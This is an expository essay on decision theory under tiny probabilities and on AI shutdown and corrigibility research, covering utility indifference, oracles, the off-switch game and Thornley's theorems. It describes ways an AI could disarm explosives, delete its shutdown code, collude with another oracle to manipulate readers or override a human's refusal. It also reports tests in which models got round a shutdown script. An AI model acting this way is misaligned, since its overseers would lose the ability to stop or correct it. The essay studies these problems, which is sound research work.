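One remedy is the "chicken rule", under which the agent immediately takes any action it proves it won't take. A consistent agent then can't prove in advance that it will avoid an action. Under the version for agents that use probabilities, the agent takes any action to which it gives probability zero. A more common remedy is *ε-exploration*, in which the agent takes each action at random with some small probability. Like Selten's trembles, this gives every action a positive probability.

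With exploration, an agent that intends to take the 5 still takes the 10 with some small probability ε, say 0.01. Its expected payoff given that it takes the 10 is then (0.01 × 10)/0.01 = 10, so it switches to the 10. The result is the same for any positive ε, but at ε = 0 the expectation is 0/0, which is undefined.

In one forum discussion of this remedy, a participant thought it unlikely that the answer would depend on how the noise was added. But it can. Suppose the agent may take the 10 by accident in two ways. With probability ε its hand slips and it keeps the note, and with probability δ it fumbles and tears the note, which is then worthless. If it never takes the 10 on purpose, its expected payoff given that it takes the 10 is

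10ε/(ε + δ),

which is more than 5 only if slips are more common than fumbles. With ε = 0.002 and δ = 0.001, the 10 seems to be worth $6.67. With the two numbers swapped, it seems to be worth $3.33, and the agent keeps taking the 5. Dividing both numbers by a million changes nothing. As in Myerson's three-by-three game, the choice depends on the relative frequency of two events that almost never happen.

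An agent that reached for the 10 on purpose would not tear it. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* raises the deeper objection that an action taken by chance can differ from the same action taken deliberately, for instance in how well others can predict it. The essay's example is a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate the agent. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The imitator can predict the agent's deliberate choices but not its random ones.

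While the agent cooperates, so does the imitator. A random defection earns the agent 4 instead of 3, so it learns that defecting scores higher and starts to defect deliberately. The imitator then defects too, and both get 1. Random cooperation now earns the agent 0, so it keeps defecting. The agent measured the results of its random actions correctly, but those results poorly predict what happens when it acts deliberately.

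The same essay also warns that exploration could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. If the chance of a random action is 1 percent each time, the chance of at least one in 100 decisions is 63 percent. *Musings on Exploration* describes a different problem with making ε smaller. The agent divides its estimates by a tiny probability, which magnifies small errors in them. In the five-and-ten problem with ε = 0.01, random choices of the 10 contribute $0.10 to the agent's average payoff. If the agent misjudges that contribution by up to $0.001, it values the 10 at between $9.90 and $10.10. With ε = 0.0001, the contribution is only $0.001, and the same error lets the estimate fall anywhere between $0 and $20. Exploration therefore helps only if the agent's errors shrink faster than ε.

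### The troll under the bridge

The Troll Bridge problem was designed to show that these remedies can mislead an agent. The forum essay *Troll Bridge* attributes the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a "dumb" reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the version for agents that use probabilities, the dumb reason is the chicken rule, which makes the agent cross if it gave crossing probability zero. Otherwise the agent chooses the action with the higher expected payoff. The agent is certain of anything it can prove.

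It can then reason as follows.

1. Suppose I can prove that crossing yields −10, and I cross anyway.
2. I am certain of what I can prove, so I expected −10 from crossing and 0 from wading. I can't have crossed for the payoff.
3. The chicken rule must have made me cross, so the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if I can prove that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10.

Löb's theorem now lets the agent prove that crossing yields −10, so it wades. It would also wade if the explosion were worth only −0.000001, giving up 10 to avoid a tiny loss. It treats the explosion as certain, however unlikely it thinks the chicken rule is to apply.

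Exploration doesn't help if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random, because the same proof still works. According to the essay, an agent that learns from experience may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop crossing.

A simpler learner that never looks for proofs can learn either to cross or to wade, depending on its first expectations, which make no difference for the agent that reasons by proof. Suppose the learner explores in 1 percent of rounds and crosses in half of those. If it usually crosses on purpose, its crossings are worth 9.90 on average. If it usually wades, all its crossings are random and each is worth −10. For any small ε, the learner's experience therefore reinforces whichever habit it has.

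One commenter considered the agent's reasoning sane, because an agent that crosses for a good reason must have proved that its own logic is consistent. No consistent system of this kind can prove that, so crossing really is a sign of trouble. The essay's author replied that a chess player considering a move should work out what would follow on the board, without first assuming that anyone who made the move must be insane. Otherwise the player might reject a good move only because they expect to reject it.

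The author's reply is persuasive about the agent's reasoning, since crossing cannot make arithmetic inconsistent. But the troll punishes one particular way of thinking, and the author concedes that such cases are rare and that the problem may be too hard to solve. Dropping the chicken rule would bring back empty proofs like the one about the $10 note, and the author considers those far more common.

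### What would have happened otherwise

*Causal decision theory* avoids the division by zero. It judges an action by what the action would cause, and an agent can hold a view about that without giving the action any probability. Participants in another forum discussion disagreed about whether this theory also has a jump. One asked what would happen if someone who always cooperates were to defect. A sceptic compared this to asking what would follow if 1 equalled 2. Others suggested taking the limit for a person whose probability of cooperating approaches 1, or distinguished things people don't want to do, such as burning a dollar, from things they can't do, such as travelling faster than light. One participant concluded that causal decision theory gives a different answer when an action's probability is zero from the one it approaches as the probability nears zero, and that a better theory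 would not.

Whether there is a jump depends on where the agent's causal beliefs come from. An agent that knows how banknotes work expects $10 from taking the $10 note, whether its probability of taking it is zero or one in a million. The jump appears if the agent has to infer an action's effects from cases in which it takes that action, because there are no such cases when the probability is zero.

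In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a little noise is harmless under both theories. One box contains $1,000. A second contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. If the prediction is right with probability *p* whatever the agent does, evidential decision theory compares

- one box: 1,000,000*p*
- both boxes: 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *p*).

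Taking one box has the higher expected payoff when the predictor's accuracy, *p*, is above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. With a perfect predictor, taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. At 99 percent accuracy, the expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000. The gap shrinks from $999,000 to $979,000, but one box is still better. An agent who follows causal decision theory takes both boxes at every accuracy, because the contents are already fixed and the second box adds $1,000 either way.

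The evidential calculation works even for an agent certain to take one box, because the predictor's behavior in either case is part of the problem description. An agent that had to learn this behavior by exploring could be misled. If the predictor foresees only deliberate choices, an agent that normally takes one box gets $1,001,000 whenever it takes both at random. So it learns to take both, and from then on it usually gets $1,000.

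### Programs that read each other's code

LaVictoire and colleagues compare Newcomb's problem to a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a computer program, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. With the payoffs above, two players who choose actions directly both defect and get 1 each. In the 1980s, R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3, and a player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1.

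The weakness is that an extra space in the code is enough to cause mutual defection. Howard wrote his program in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a mathematical formula, so even the two original versions would have defected against each other.

A more flexible program could run the opponent's code to see how the opponent treats it, then do the same. But if both players submit such a program, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever finishes. Glass (2026) points out in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that the rule "share if and only if they would share with me" has two consistent outcomes, and that no finite chain of reasoning selects one. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the programs' probabilities of cooperating, the rule requires only that *c*₁ = *c*₂, so any common value from 0 to 1 satisfies it.

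Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a small change. The program first cooperates outright with probability ε, and runs the opponent only if it doesn't. The probabilities must now satisfy

*c*₁ = ε + (1 − ε)*c*₂ and *c*₂ = ε + (1 − ε)*c*₁,

and the only solution is *c*₁ = *c*₂ = 1. With ε = 0.01, the chain of programs running each other ends after 100 runs on average, and it exceeds 500 runs in less than 1 percent of cases. Whichever program ends the chain does so by cooperating, and every program before it copies that choice. Both players therefore cooperate with probability one and get exactly 3. The small chance of a fixed move settles the result, as the small chance of tit-for-tat did in the repeated game. If the programs defected outright with probability ε instead, the only solution would be for both to defect.

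Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates 1 percent of the time and defects otherwise. It gets 0.99 on average, and the defector gets 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03. More generally, an opponent that cooperates with probability *q* gets

1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q*.

The opponent's payoff rises with *q* as long as ε is below two thirds, so the opponent does best to cooperate fully. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives the same limit and notes that a positive ε in just one of the two programs is enough for cooperation.

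With a smaller ε, a program loses less to defectors but runs longer. Suppose the players' computers stop the chain after 100 runs and count an unfinished program as defecting. The chance that a program finishes within the limit is 63 percent with ε = 0.01, but only 10 percent with ε = 0.001. For a fixed time limit, cooperation disappears as ε goes to zero, and for a fixed ε it becomes certain as the time limit grows. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives the example of a program that defects whenever its simulation of the opponent takes more than a second. In an interview with Filan (2026), *49*, Oesterheld suggested that software could recognise the repetitive pattern and choose the length of the chain at random, without running every step.

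### Ties among cooperative programs

The programs that cooperate only with copies form a strict equilibrium, since switching to any other program loses at least 2. Oesterheld's programs don't, because a program that cooperates unconditionally does just as well against one of them, getting 3. If each simulated run reduced a player's payoff even slightly, a player facing Oesterheld's program would do better to submit the unconditional cooperator. The pair of simulating programs would then no longer be an equilibrium, and the best reply to the unconditional cooperator is a program that defects. The same problem arises in Vardy's games, where followers wouldn't give up any payoff to see a move they already expected.

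Glass points out that when a population has no defectors, unconditional cooperators do as well as conditional ones, so nothing stops them from spreading, and each one makes defection more profitable. With ε = 0.01 and the payoffs above, a defector would do better than Oesterheld's programs once unconditional cooperators made up about 66 percent of the population.

One could prevent this by exploiting unconditional cooperators. LaVictoire and colleagues argue that sparing them is a mistake, and compare them to a cold virus, which people don't feel obliged to spread just because it hasn't mutated into something worse. Oesterheld told Filan that the matter is less clear against a strategic opponent, who might choose at random between an unconditional cooperator and a program that checks how others treat unconditional cooperators. Exploiting the first could then lead the second to defect.

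LaVictoire and colleagues' programs use proofs instead of simulation. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, Löb's theorem guarantees that both find such a proof, so the theorem that makes an agent take the $5 leads to cooperation here. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent defects against programs that always defect, so it exploits programs that always cooperate.

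Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that FairBot and the simulating program cooperate with each other, while FairBot and a program that cooperates only with copies of itself defect against each other. PrudentBot needs an adjustment, because the simulating program cooperates with defectors 1 percent of the time. If PrudentBot requires opponents to defect against defectors at least 99 percent of the time, it and the simulating program cooperate. If it requires 99.5 percent, it defects, and the simulating program gets 0.99 instead of 3. If it requires certainty, any chance that the simulating program cooperates with a defector, however small, prevents the two from cooperating.

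### More players and less exact readers

With three players, each program simulates two others, so at ε = 0.01 each run starts 1.98 more runs on average, and the number of runs grows without limit. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by having each program first use random numbers shared by all the programs to set the length of the chain of simulations. It then simulates the others only on shorter chains, so the process always ends. With shared random numbers, such programs can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than the others could force them down to. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot sustain some outcomes that programs comparing exact code can.

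Randomness can also make a program harder to understand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model was right 88 percent of the time, but the models were significantly less accurate on strategies that randomise. A player who misreads Oesterheld's program may not realise that they would do better by cooperating with it.

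Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, focus on proof-based programs because programs that naively simulate each other may never stop running. They used a computer to check the theory of programs with limits on proof length, then let programs see only partial information about their opponents. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, equilibria could sustain more cooperation when transparency was higher.

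Glass replaces code with ordinary English. Players write their strategies in English, and a language model reads both texts and decides whether one player shares money with the other. In a tournament of nine strategies, the winner was the one that shares if and only if the other player would share with it. When this strategy played against its own copy, the model decided that it would share. The rule would also have been satisfied if both copies had refused, so the cooperation came from how the model read the text.

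## AI systems designed to be indifferent, 2010 to 2026

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed a way to remove an AI system's incentive to resist being switched off. In his example, people have wired an AI to explosives, and someone is ready to set them off at the first sign of misbehaviour. The AI can usually achieve more of its goal, whatever that is, by surviving, so it has a reason to take control of the explosives or of the person with the detonator. Armstrong suggested changing the AI's goal so that it expects exactly the same utility whether the explosives go off or fail.

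### A term that cancels the loss

Suppose a random event, such as a quantum measurement, determines whether the explosives work. Given everything that has happened up to then, let *U*₁ be the AI's average payoff if they go off and *U*₀ its average payoff if they fail. Armstrong leaves the payoffs unchanged where the explosives fail and adds a compensating term, *U*₀ − *U*₁, where they go off. The average there becomes

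*U*₁ + (*U*₀ − *U*₁) = *U*₀.

If the AI's expected payoff is 10 from surviving and 0 from an explosion, the designers add 10 to its payoff for an explosion. The AI then expects 10 either way, so it gains nothing by changing the odds of an explosion. The designers must be able to edit its payoffs, but they don't need to understand its goal.

This creates a tie, which any error in the term will break. With a term of 10.01, the AI prefers the explosion by 0.01 and will make the explosives more reliable if it gives up nothing by doing so. With a term of 9.99, it will disarm them. It would give up at most 0.01 to do either, but an exact maximiser acts on even a weak motive when nothing outweighs it.

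One reply is that the term doesn't have to be correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, stress that designers must calculate such terms from the AI's own estimate of how the world works, even if that estimate is wrong. Suppose the AI expects 10 from surviving but would actually get 12. A term of 10 leaves it indifferent, while the correct term, 12, would make it seek the explosion.

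This prevents errors about the world from breaking the tie, but errors in the calculation can still break it. If the AI estimates its prospects by sampling possible futures, for example, two separate estimates of the same quantity will differ slightly. The term cancels the loss exactly only if the AI uses the same estimate in the term and in its decision.

Armstrong also warns of a problem similar to evidential decision theory's problem with actions of probability zero. If the AI works out that the explosives cannot fail, *U*₀ becomes an average over impossible worlds, which means dividing zero by zero. This is one reason he recommends a quantum measurement, which the AI cannot predict.

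### When a small cost breaks the tie

The proposal's term makes the AI indifferent only to whether the explosives work once someone has triggered them, and gives it no reward for provoking people into triggering them. This counts against a prediction from an online discussion of the proposal, in which one participant expected an indifferent AI to destroy itself by chance after a few decisions because destruction would always tie with its best alternative.

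In an example from the same discussion, an AI wants to make paperclips. If it misbehaves, it makes 1,000 before people trigger the explosives, and it would make 2 more if the explosives failed. If it behaves, it makes 999 and then 2 more. It can also disarm the explosives before misbehaving, with a 50 percent chance of losing one paperclip.

| | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehave, leave the explosives alone | 1000 | 1002 |
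| Behave | 1001 | 1001 |
| Disarm the explosives, then misbehave | 1001.5 | 1001.5 |

Without the term, the AI disarms the explosives. With it, the AI counts the 2 paperclips it would have made if the explosives had failed, so it leaves them alone and misbehaves openly. People can then see what it is doing and blow it up. If disarming the explosives lost the AI no paperclips, the first and third options would tie at 1002. The small loss breaks the tie in the designers' favour, and a loss of a billionth of a paperclip would be enough.

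A small benefit would have the opposite effect. If the detonator contained enough spare wire to give the AI a 50 percent chance of making an extra paperclip, disarming the explosives would be worth 1002.5, so the AI would do it first. Interfering with a safety device usually takes some effort, so it is more likely to have a small drawback than a small benefit. But designers who rely on that drawback must rule out every way of interfering that has even a slightly useful by-product.

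### Why an indifferent AI may delete its off switch

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Armstrong asked for more than indifference. Thorstad summarises their requirements in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026): an AI should tolerate being shut down, avoid deceiving its programmers, tend to repair a broken shutdown button, and keep the button working as the AI itself changes. An indifferent AI has no reason to repair the button or keep it working.

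Arbital's web article *Utility indifference* credits the argument to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. Suppose the AI pursues its normal goal until someone presses the button, then pursues a second goal of shutting down safely. It expects 10 from normal operation and 6 from a safe shutdown, so the compensating term is 4.

Now suppose the AI deletes the code that shuts it down. If someone presses the button, the result is a disaster, worth −50 by the second goal. But the compensating term rises to 60, so the AI still expects 10. It loses nothing by deleting the code, and if keeping the code uses memory worth 0.001, an exact maximiser deletes it.

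This happens because the AI recalculates the term as its prospects change. If it judged the future by today's term, it would consider deleting the code very bad. But it would then also disapprove of later versions of itself that used a different term, so it would have a reason to prevent the recalculation. Armstrong had warned in 2010 that preserving indifference in a self-improving AI would require great care.

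Another proposal on the Arbital page makes the AI treat the probability of a button press as fixed at, say, 25 percent, whatever it does. This removes the motive to change that probability but gives the AI a reason to control when the button is pressed. For example, the AI can buy a lottery ticket and plan to press the button itself unless the ticket wins. The button then stays unpressed only if the ticket wins. The AI assigns that outcome a fixed probability of 75 percent, so it acts as if it had a 75 percent chance of winning, even if the real chance is one in a million.

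Some simpler learning programs don't need a compensating term. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied programs that cannot modify themselves and that people sometimes interrupt. One standard type, the Q-learner, values each situation by the best action available there. It doesn't learn to avoid interruptions, because it calculates this value as if it will always be able to take that action. Another type, Sarsa, values a situation by what actually happened next, so it may learn to avoid places where people interrupt it. A small change to its learning rule prevents this.

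Designers can also base the reward on something the AI cannot influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that gives wristbands to concertgoers who are old enough to drink, then serves drinks at the bar. It earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. People check one in a hundred of its wristband decisions and deduct 1 for each mistake they find. The robot gives everyone a wristband because serving more drinks earns it far more than it loses in penalties.

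The designers can instead reward each drink according to whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. The robot cannot influence that, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. Someone who looks too young is too young two thirds of the time, so the robot gains only 0.01 × (2/3 − 1/3), or about 0.0033, by withholding a wristband from that person. A stray bonus of 0.004 for each wristband handed out would make the robot give one to everybody again.

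### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, apply indifference to an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. An oracle can still affect the world through the people who read its answers, and it might persuade them to give it more power. To remove its motive to persuade readers, Armstrong and O'Rourke reward the oracle only when nobody reads its answer.

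Suppose someone asks for the price of a share in three months' time. With a small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits three months and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise it gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down, and only then shows people the answer. The oracle doesn't know in advance which will happen. Its reward is

*I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 if the system erases the answer and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true value, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *S* is a score that is highest on average when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. The oracle therefore predicts what will happen if nobody reads its prediction.

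Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would have been, plus 60 percent of the prediction. For example, if a company would have made 6 and the network predicted 6, the company made 7.8. With training, the network's error fell to zero for answers that the system erased, but not for answers that people read.

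The oracle is indifferent to everything that happens after people read its answer, so its incentive to answer accurately depends on how often the system erases answers. Suppose the system erases 1 percent of answers, and an erased answer earns 1 if it is accurate and 0.95 if it is manipulative. Giving the manipulative answer lowers the oracle's average reward by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. If a flaw in the design lets the oracle earn more than about 0.0005 by influencing readers, it gives the manipulative answer. If the system erases only one answer in 10,000, a gain of about 0.000005 is enough.

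Users lose the answer each time an erasure happens, so they want few erasures. But making erasures rarer makes the oracle easier to corrupt, and with none it has no incentive to be accurate. The outcome depends on the ratio of two small terms, as it does for the seller who cares slightly about the truth.

If the oracle can adjust its answer continuously, any leak distorts the answer, but a small leak distorts it only slightly. Suppose the score is −(*F* − *o*)², so that moving the answer a distance *d* from the best prediction lowers the score after an erasure by *d*². If erasures happen 1 percent of the time and the leaked reward is 0.001 for each unit by which the answer moves readers upwards, the oracle shifts its answer by about 0.05. With a leak a tenth as large, the shift is about 0.005.

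The design also requires that the oracle be unable to manipulate the automatic scoring. After an erasure, someone must still test the question in practice, so an oracle can usefully predict whether a treatment works only if someone tries the treatment when nobody has seen the prediction. People must also not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first might expect this and predict what will happen once they have read the second one's answer.

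### Oracles that refuse deals

Armstrong has also considered two oracles that could help each other at their users' expense. Neither oracle gains anything when people read its own message, but if people read a manipulative message from one, they might build a dangerous AI that gives the other the highest possible reward.

Suppose the system independently erases each oracle's message with a probability of 1 percent. When the system erases an oracle's message, that oracle scores 0.9 for an honest answer. For a manipulative answer, it scores 1 if the other oracle's manipulation has succeeded and 0 if the system has erased both messages. Its expected score after an erasure is therefore 0.9 if both oracles are honest and 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 if both manipulate. A deal to manipulate is attractive to any oracle that can rely on the other to keep it, and becomes more attractive as erasures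 become rarer.

Armstrong proposed an oracle that rejects all such deals by reasoning in two steps. It first works out what the other oracle would do if the first oracle's message were a harmless default, such as a blank page. It then chooses its best response to that behavior, as if its choice could not affect the other oracle. A blank page creates no dangerous AI, so the other oracle does best by being honest, and the first therefore answers honestly too.

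The argument requires that the other oracle score strictly better by being honest in the first step. In this example, honesty earns it 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 more on average. If an honest and a manipulative answer scored equally well, the other oracle could send either, and even the smallest leaked reward would determine its choice.

The proposal also requires the oracle to be certain about where it is, because another AI might be simulating it, ready to reward a manipulative answer. In the earlier example, where manipulation lost the oracle only 0.0005, a one in a thousand chance of earning an extra 1 from a simulator would change its answer. Armstrong suggests telling the oracle to give most worlds with such a simulator a probability of exactly zero. One participant in the discussion doubted that designers could give a trained system this certainty just by putting an instruction in the question.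 Armstrong cautions that an AI that reasons this way would design a successor that doesn't.

### Deferring to a human who sometimes errs

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a different approach in 2017 with the *off-switch game*, in which a robot allows people to switch it off because it is unsure what they want. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) explains the game with an assistant, Rob, who is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob wants whatever is best for Alice but doesn't know what the hotel is worth to her. He can book it, do nothing, or propose it and let her decide. If she refuses, this is equivalent to switching him off.

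If Rob thinks the hotel's value is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, booking it is worth 10 on average. If he asks, Alice approves 60 percent of the time, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks its proposal could be either good or bad.

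A robot that is certain its action is worth 1 gains nothing by deferring to a human. Acting yields 1, and so does deferring to a human who never errs. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability ε > 0, deferring yields 1 − ε, so the robot acts without asking, however small ε is.

Now suppose the action is worth 1 with probability 0.8 and −1 otherwise. Acting yields 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Deferring yields

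0.8(1 − ε) − 0.2ε = 0.8 − ε,

so the robot defers as long as ε is below 0.2. In general, if the robot thinks its action is bad with probability *d*, where *d* is less than one half, it defers exactly when ε is below *d*. Bagwell's follower compares doubt about the leader with noise in the signal by the same rule.

Neth's main objection is that even a low error rate can matter if a robot is confident enough. If Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, booking it has an expected value of 40 and asking her first has an expected value of 40.5. An error rate above about 1.2 percent in her answers would then make him book without asking. Her answer might be wrong because she mishears the question, lies, or deceives herself about what she wants.

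With an error rate of 2 percent, Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer, but if she refused, he would book the hotel anyway. He would see only about a 16 percent chance that the refusal was a mistake, but booking would gain 45 on average if it was and lose only 5 on average if she meant it. Deferring requires him to obey her answer, while the theorem that free information never hurts a rational agent covers only listening to it.

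Rob may not even want to listen. The theorem assumes that he maximises expected payoff and is certain that he will update his beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth points out that exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic AI should give some probability to failing at it. Any such probability, however small, makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations. An AI that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may also refuse information because the information might mislead it.

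One can reply that a robot with good reason to think Alice is mistaken should overrule her. Neth accepts that overruling her can be rational, but notes that this depends on the robot's initial beliefs about what people want. The off-switch game was meant to protect people even if designers failed to specify correctly what people want, and correct beliefs about this are presumably just as hard to specify. This is a strong objection to treating the theorem as a guarantee, but it doesn't show that deference will often fail, since a robot with substantial doubt defers even to a fairly unreliable human.

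*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) identifies a further limit: the robot must already be trying to satisfy human preferences. It proposes a method meant to make any goal compatible with shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes designing a stably indifferent agent as an unsolved problem.

### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that show how difficult this is. Each relies on assumptions about rational preferences.

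An agent might be able to leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make a press more likely, with no other effects. If it prefers to keep running, it will make a press less likely, and if it prefers to shut down, it will make a press more likely, however small the preference is. For example, an agent that values continuing 0.001 more than stopping gains 0.00005 by lowering the chance of a press from 10 to 5 percent. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an extreme case of the preference for shutdown, in which an agent's reward is zero at shutdown and negative everywhere else, so it shuts down as soon as it can.

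The second theorem shows that such preferences are hard to avoid. It assumes that preferences are *complete*, meaning that if the agent prefers neither of two options, it is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover between 0 and 5 in a short life or in a long one. Between two lives of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of them. For example, if it is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long one with 3, it must prefer a long life with 4 facts to a short one with 3. In later work, Thornley uses the term "knife edge" for the exact balance that designers would need.

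The third theorem shows that an agent that cares about the future will give something up to influence the button. Suppose the fact-finding agent adds up its facts and is indifferent between these two lives:

- 6 facts today and 4 tomorrow
- 6 facts today, then shutdown.

Suppose an agent is indifferent between two lives. In the first it gets 10 facts over two days, and in the second it gets 6 facts today and is shut down tomorrow. It prefers 5 facts today and 6 tomorrow to the first life, because 11 is more than 10, so it must also prefer them to the second. It would therefore give up a fact today to avoid shutdown tomorrow. But it also prefers the first life to 7 facts today and 2 tomorrow, because 10 is more than 9, so it must prefer the second life to that option as well. It would therefore also give up a fact today to make sure it was shut down. Even an agent that is exactly indifferent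 between the two lives has reasons both to prevent shutdown and to cause it, depending on what else it can change.

### Whether a request to stop changes the picture

Thorstad objects that Thornley's first theorem leaves out the request to stop. A dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it may still drop it when its owner asks. Similarly, an AI may prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would do harm, and an AI that respects human wishes also has a direct reason to comply.

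An AI with that respect would violate Thornley's assumption that the agent doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, only about what follows. Thornley considers training an AI to dislike manipulation but doubts anyone could verify that the dislike was strong and general enough, partly because "manipulating the button" is a complicated idea. Thorstad replies that an AI can be less than perfectly obedient and still heed an urgent warning of catastrophe. He is right that the theorem alone doesn't establish such a danger. But as in the off-switch game, an AI that treats a request as evidence will change its behaviour only if it trusts the people making the request more than its own judgement.

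Some language models resist shutdown in tests, but how often they do so can change easily with their instructions. Thorstad describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the script between 88 and 95 percent of the time. With an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2 percent when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

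Google DeepMind researchers found that explaining how to comply eliminated resistance in the three models they tested. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions caused much of the original behaviour, and points out that resisting did no harm in this task. The results are consistent with that explanation, but they provide little evidence about models that have more to lose by stopping.

### A lack of preference that small improvements don't break

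Thornley's own solution is to drop completeness. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. If the first two choices were exact ties, the third would have to be one too. Thornley calls the lack of preference in the first two choices a *preferential gap*. It persists even though adding the chips improves the mint.

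He proposes agents that have preferences only between lives, or "trajectories", of the same length. No improvement, however large, makes such an agent prefer a longer life to a shorter one. With some further assumptions, the agent maximises its expected payoff while ignoring how likely each length is, as if it were certain that it could not affect when it is shut down.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that people will press the button. The agent will make 1 paperclip if they do and 10 if they don't. Resisting would reduce the chance of a press to 1 percent but would use a tenth of a paperclip's worth of wire in either case.

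| | If pressed | If not pressed | Ordinary average | Average with lengths weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Resist | 0.9 | 9.9 | 9.81 | 5.4 |

Unlike an ordinary maximiser, Thornley's agent doesn't resist shutdown, because resisting would make the outcome slightly worse whether the agent runs for a short time or a long time. It wouldn't interfere with the shutdown button even if running for longer were worth a million paperclips.

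As with Armstrong's explosives, this works only if resisting uses up something the agent values. If resisting instead saved a tenth of a paperclip's worth of wire in both cases, Thornley's agent would resist too. The gap keeps the agent from resisting for the benefits of a longer life, but not for side benefits that don't depend on how long it lives.

In this design, a little noise can keep the agent from resisting shutdown. The agent has a preference between two options only if both give positive probability to the same lengths of time before shutdown. If resisting made a button press impossible, the shorter length would have zero probability under that option, so the agent would have no preference between resisting and leaving the button alone, and might choose at random. If resisting leaves even a one-in-a-million chance of a press, the agent strictly prefers to leave the button alone.

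A more familiar objection to incomplete preferences is that others can exploit them. An agent might trade a long life with 10 paperclips for a short life, then trade the short life for a long life with 9 paperclips, ending up with less than it started with. Thornley answers that the agent can plan ahead and refuse the second trade. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past choices determine present ones in this way, but Thornley's proposal requires only that designers can train an agent to do it.

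### Training agents to vary how long they run

Thornley and several colleagues have tested DReST, a training method that reduces an agent's reward when the agent repeatedly chooses lives of the same length. The agent cannot see or remember which lengths it chose before, so it does best by choosing a length at random.

Suppose an agent plays twice, choosing a short or long life each time. It earns 1 each time, but only 0.9 the second time if it repeats its first choice. Always choosing the same length earns 1.9, while choosing by coin flip earns 1.95 on average. If each long life also brought a stray bonus of 0.001, the agent would do best by choosing long lives 50.5 percent of the time instead of 50. The penalty for repetition gives the agent a strict reason to vary its choices, so small errors in the reward change its behaviour only a little.

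Thorstad describes the most recent experiments, which Carissa Cullen and colleagues published in 2026. Agents moved around a grid collecting coins and could press a button to make the game longer. Cullen and colleagues measured the agents' neutrality and usefulness. *Neutrality* is the entropy of the probabilities of the different game lengths. With two lengths, it is 1 when they are equally likely, about 0.47 when one has a probability of 90 percent, and 0 when one is certain. *Usefulness* is the number of coins an agent collects as a share of the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

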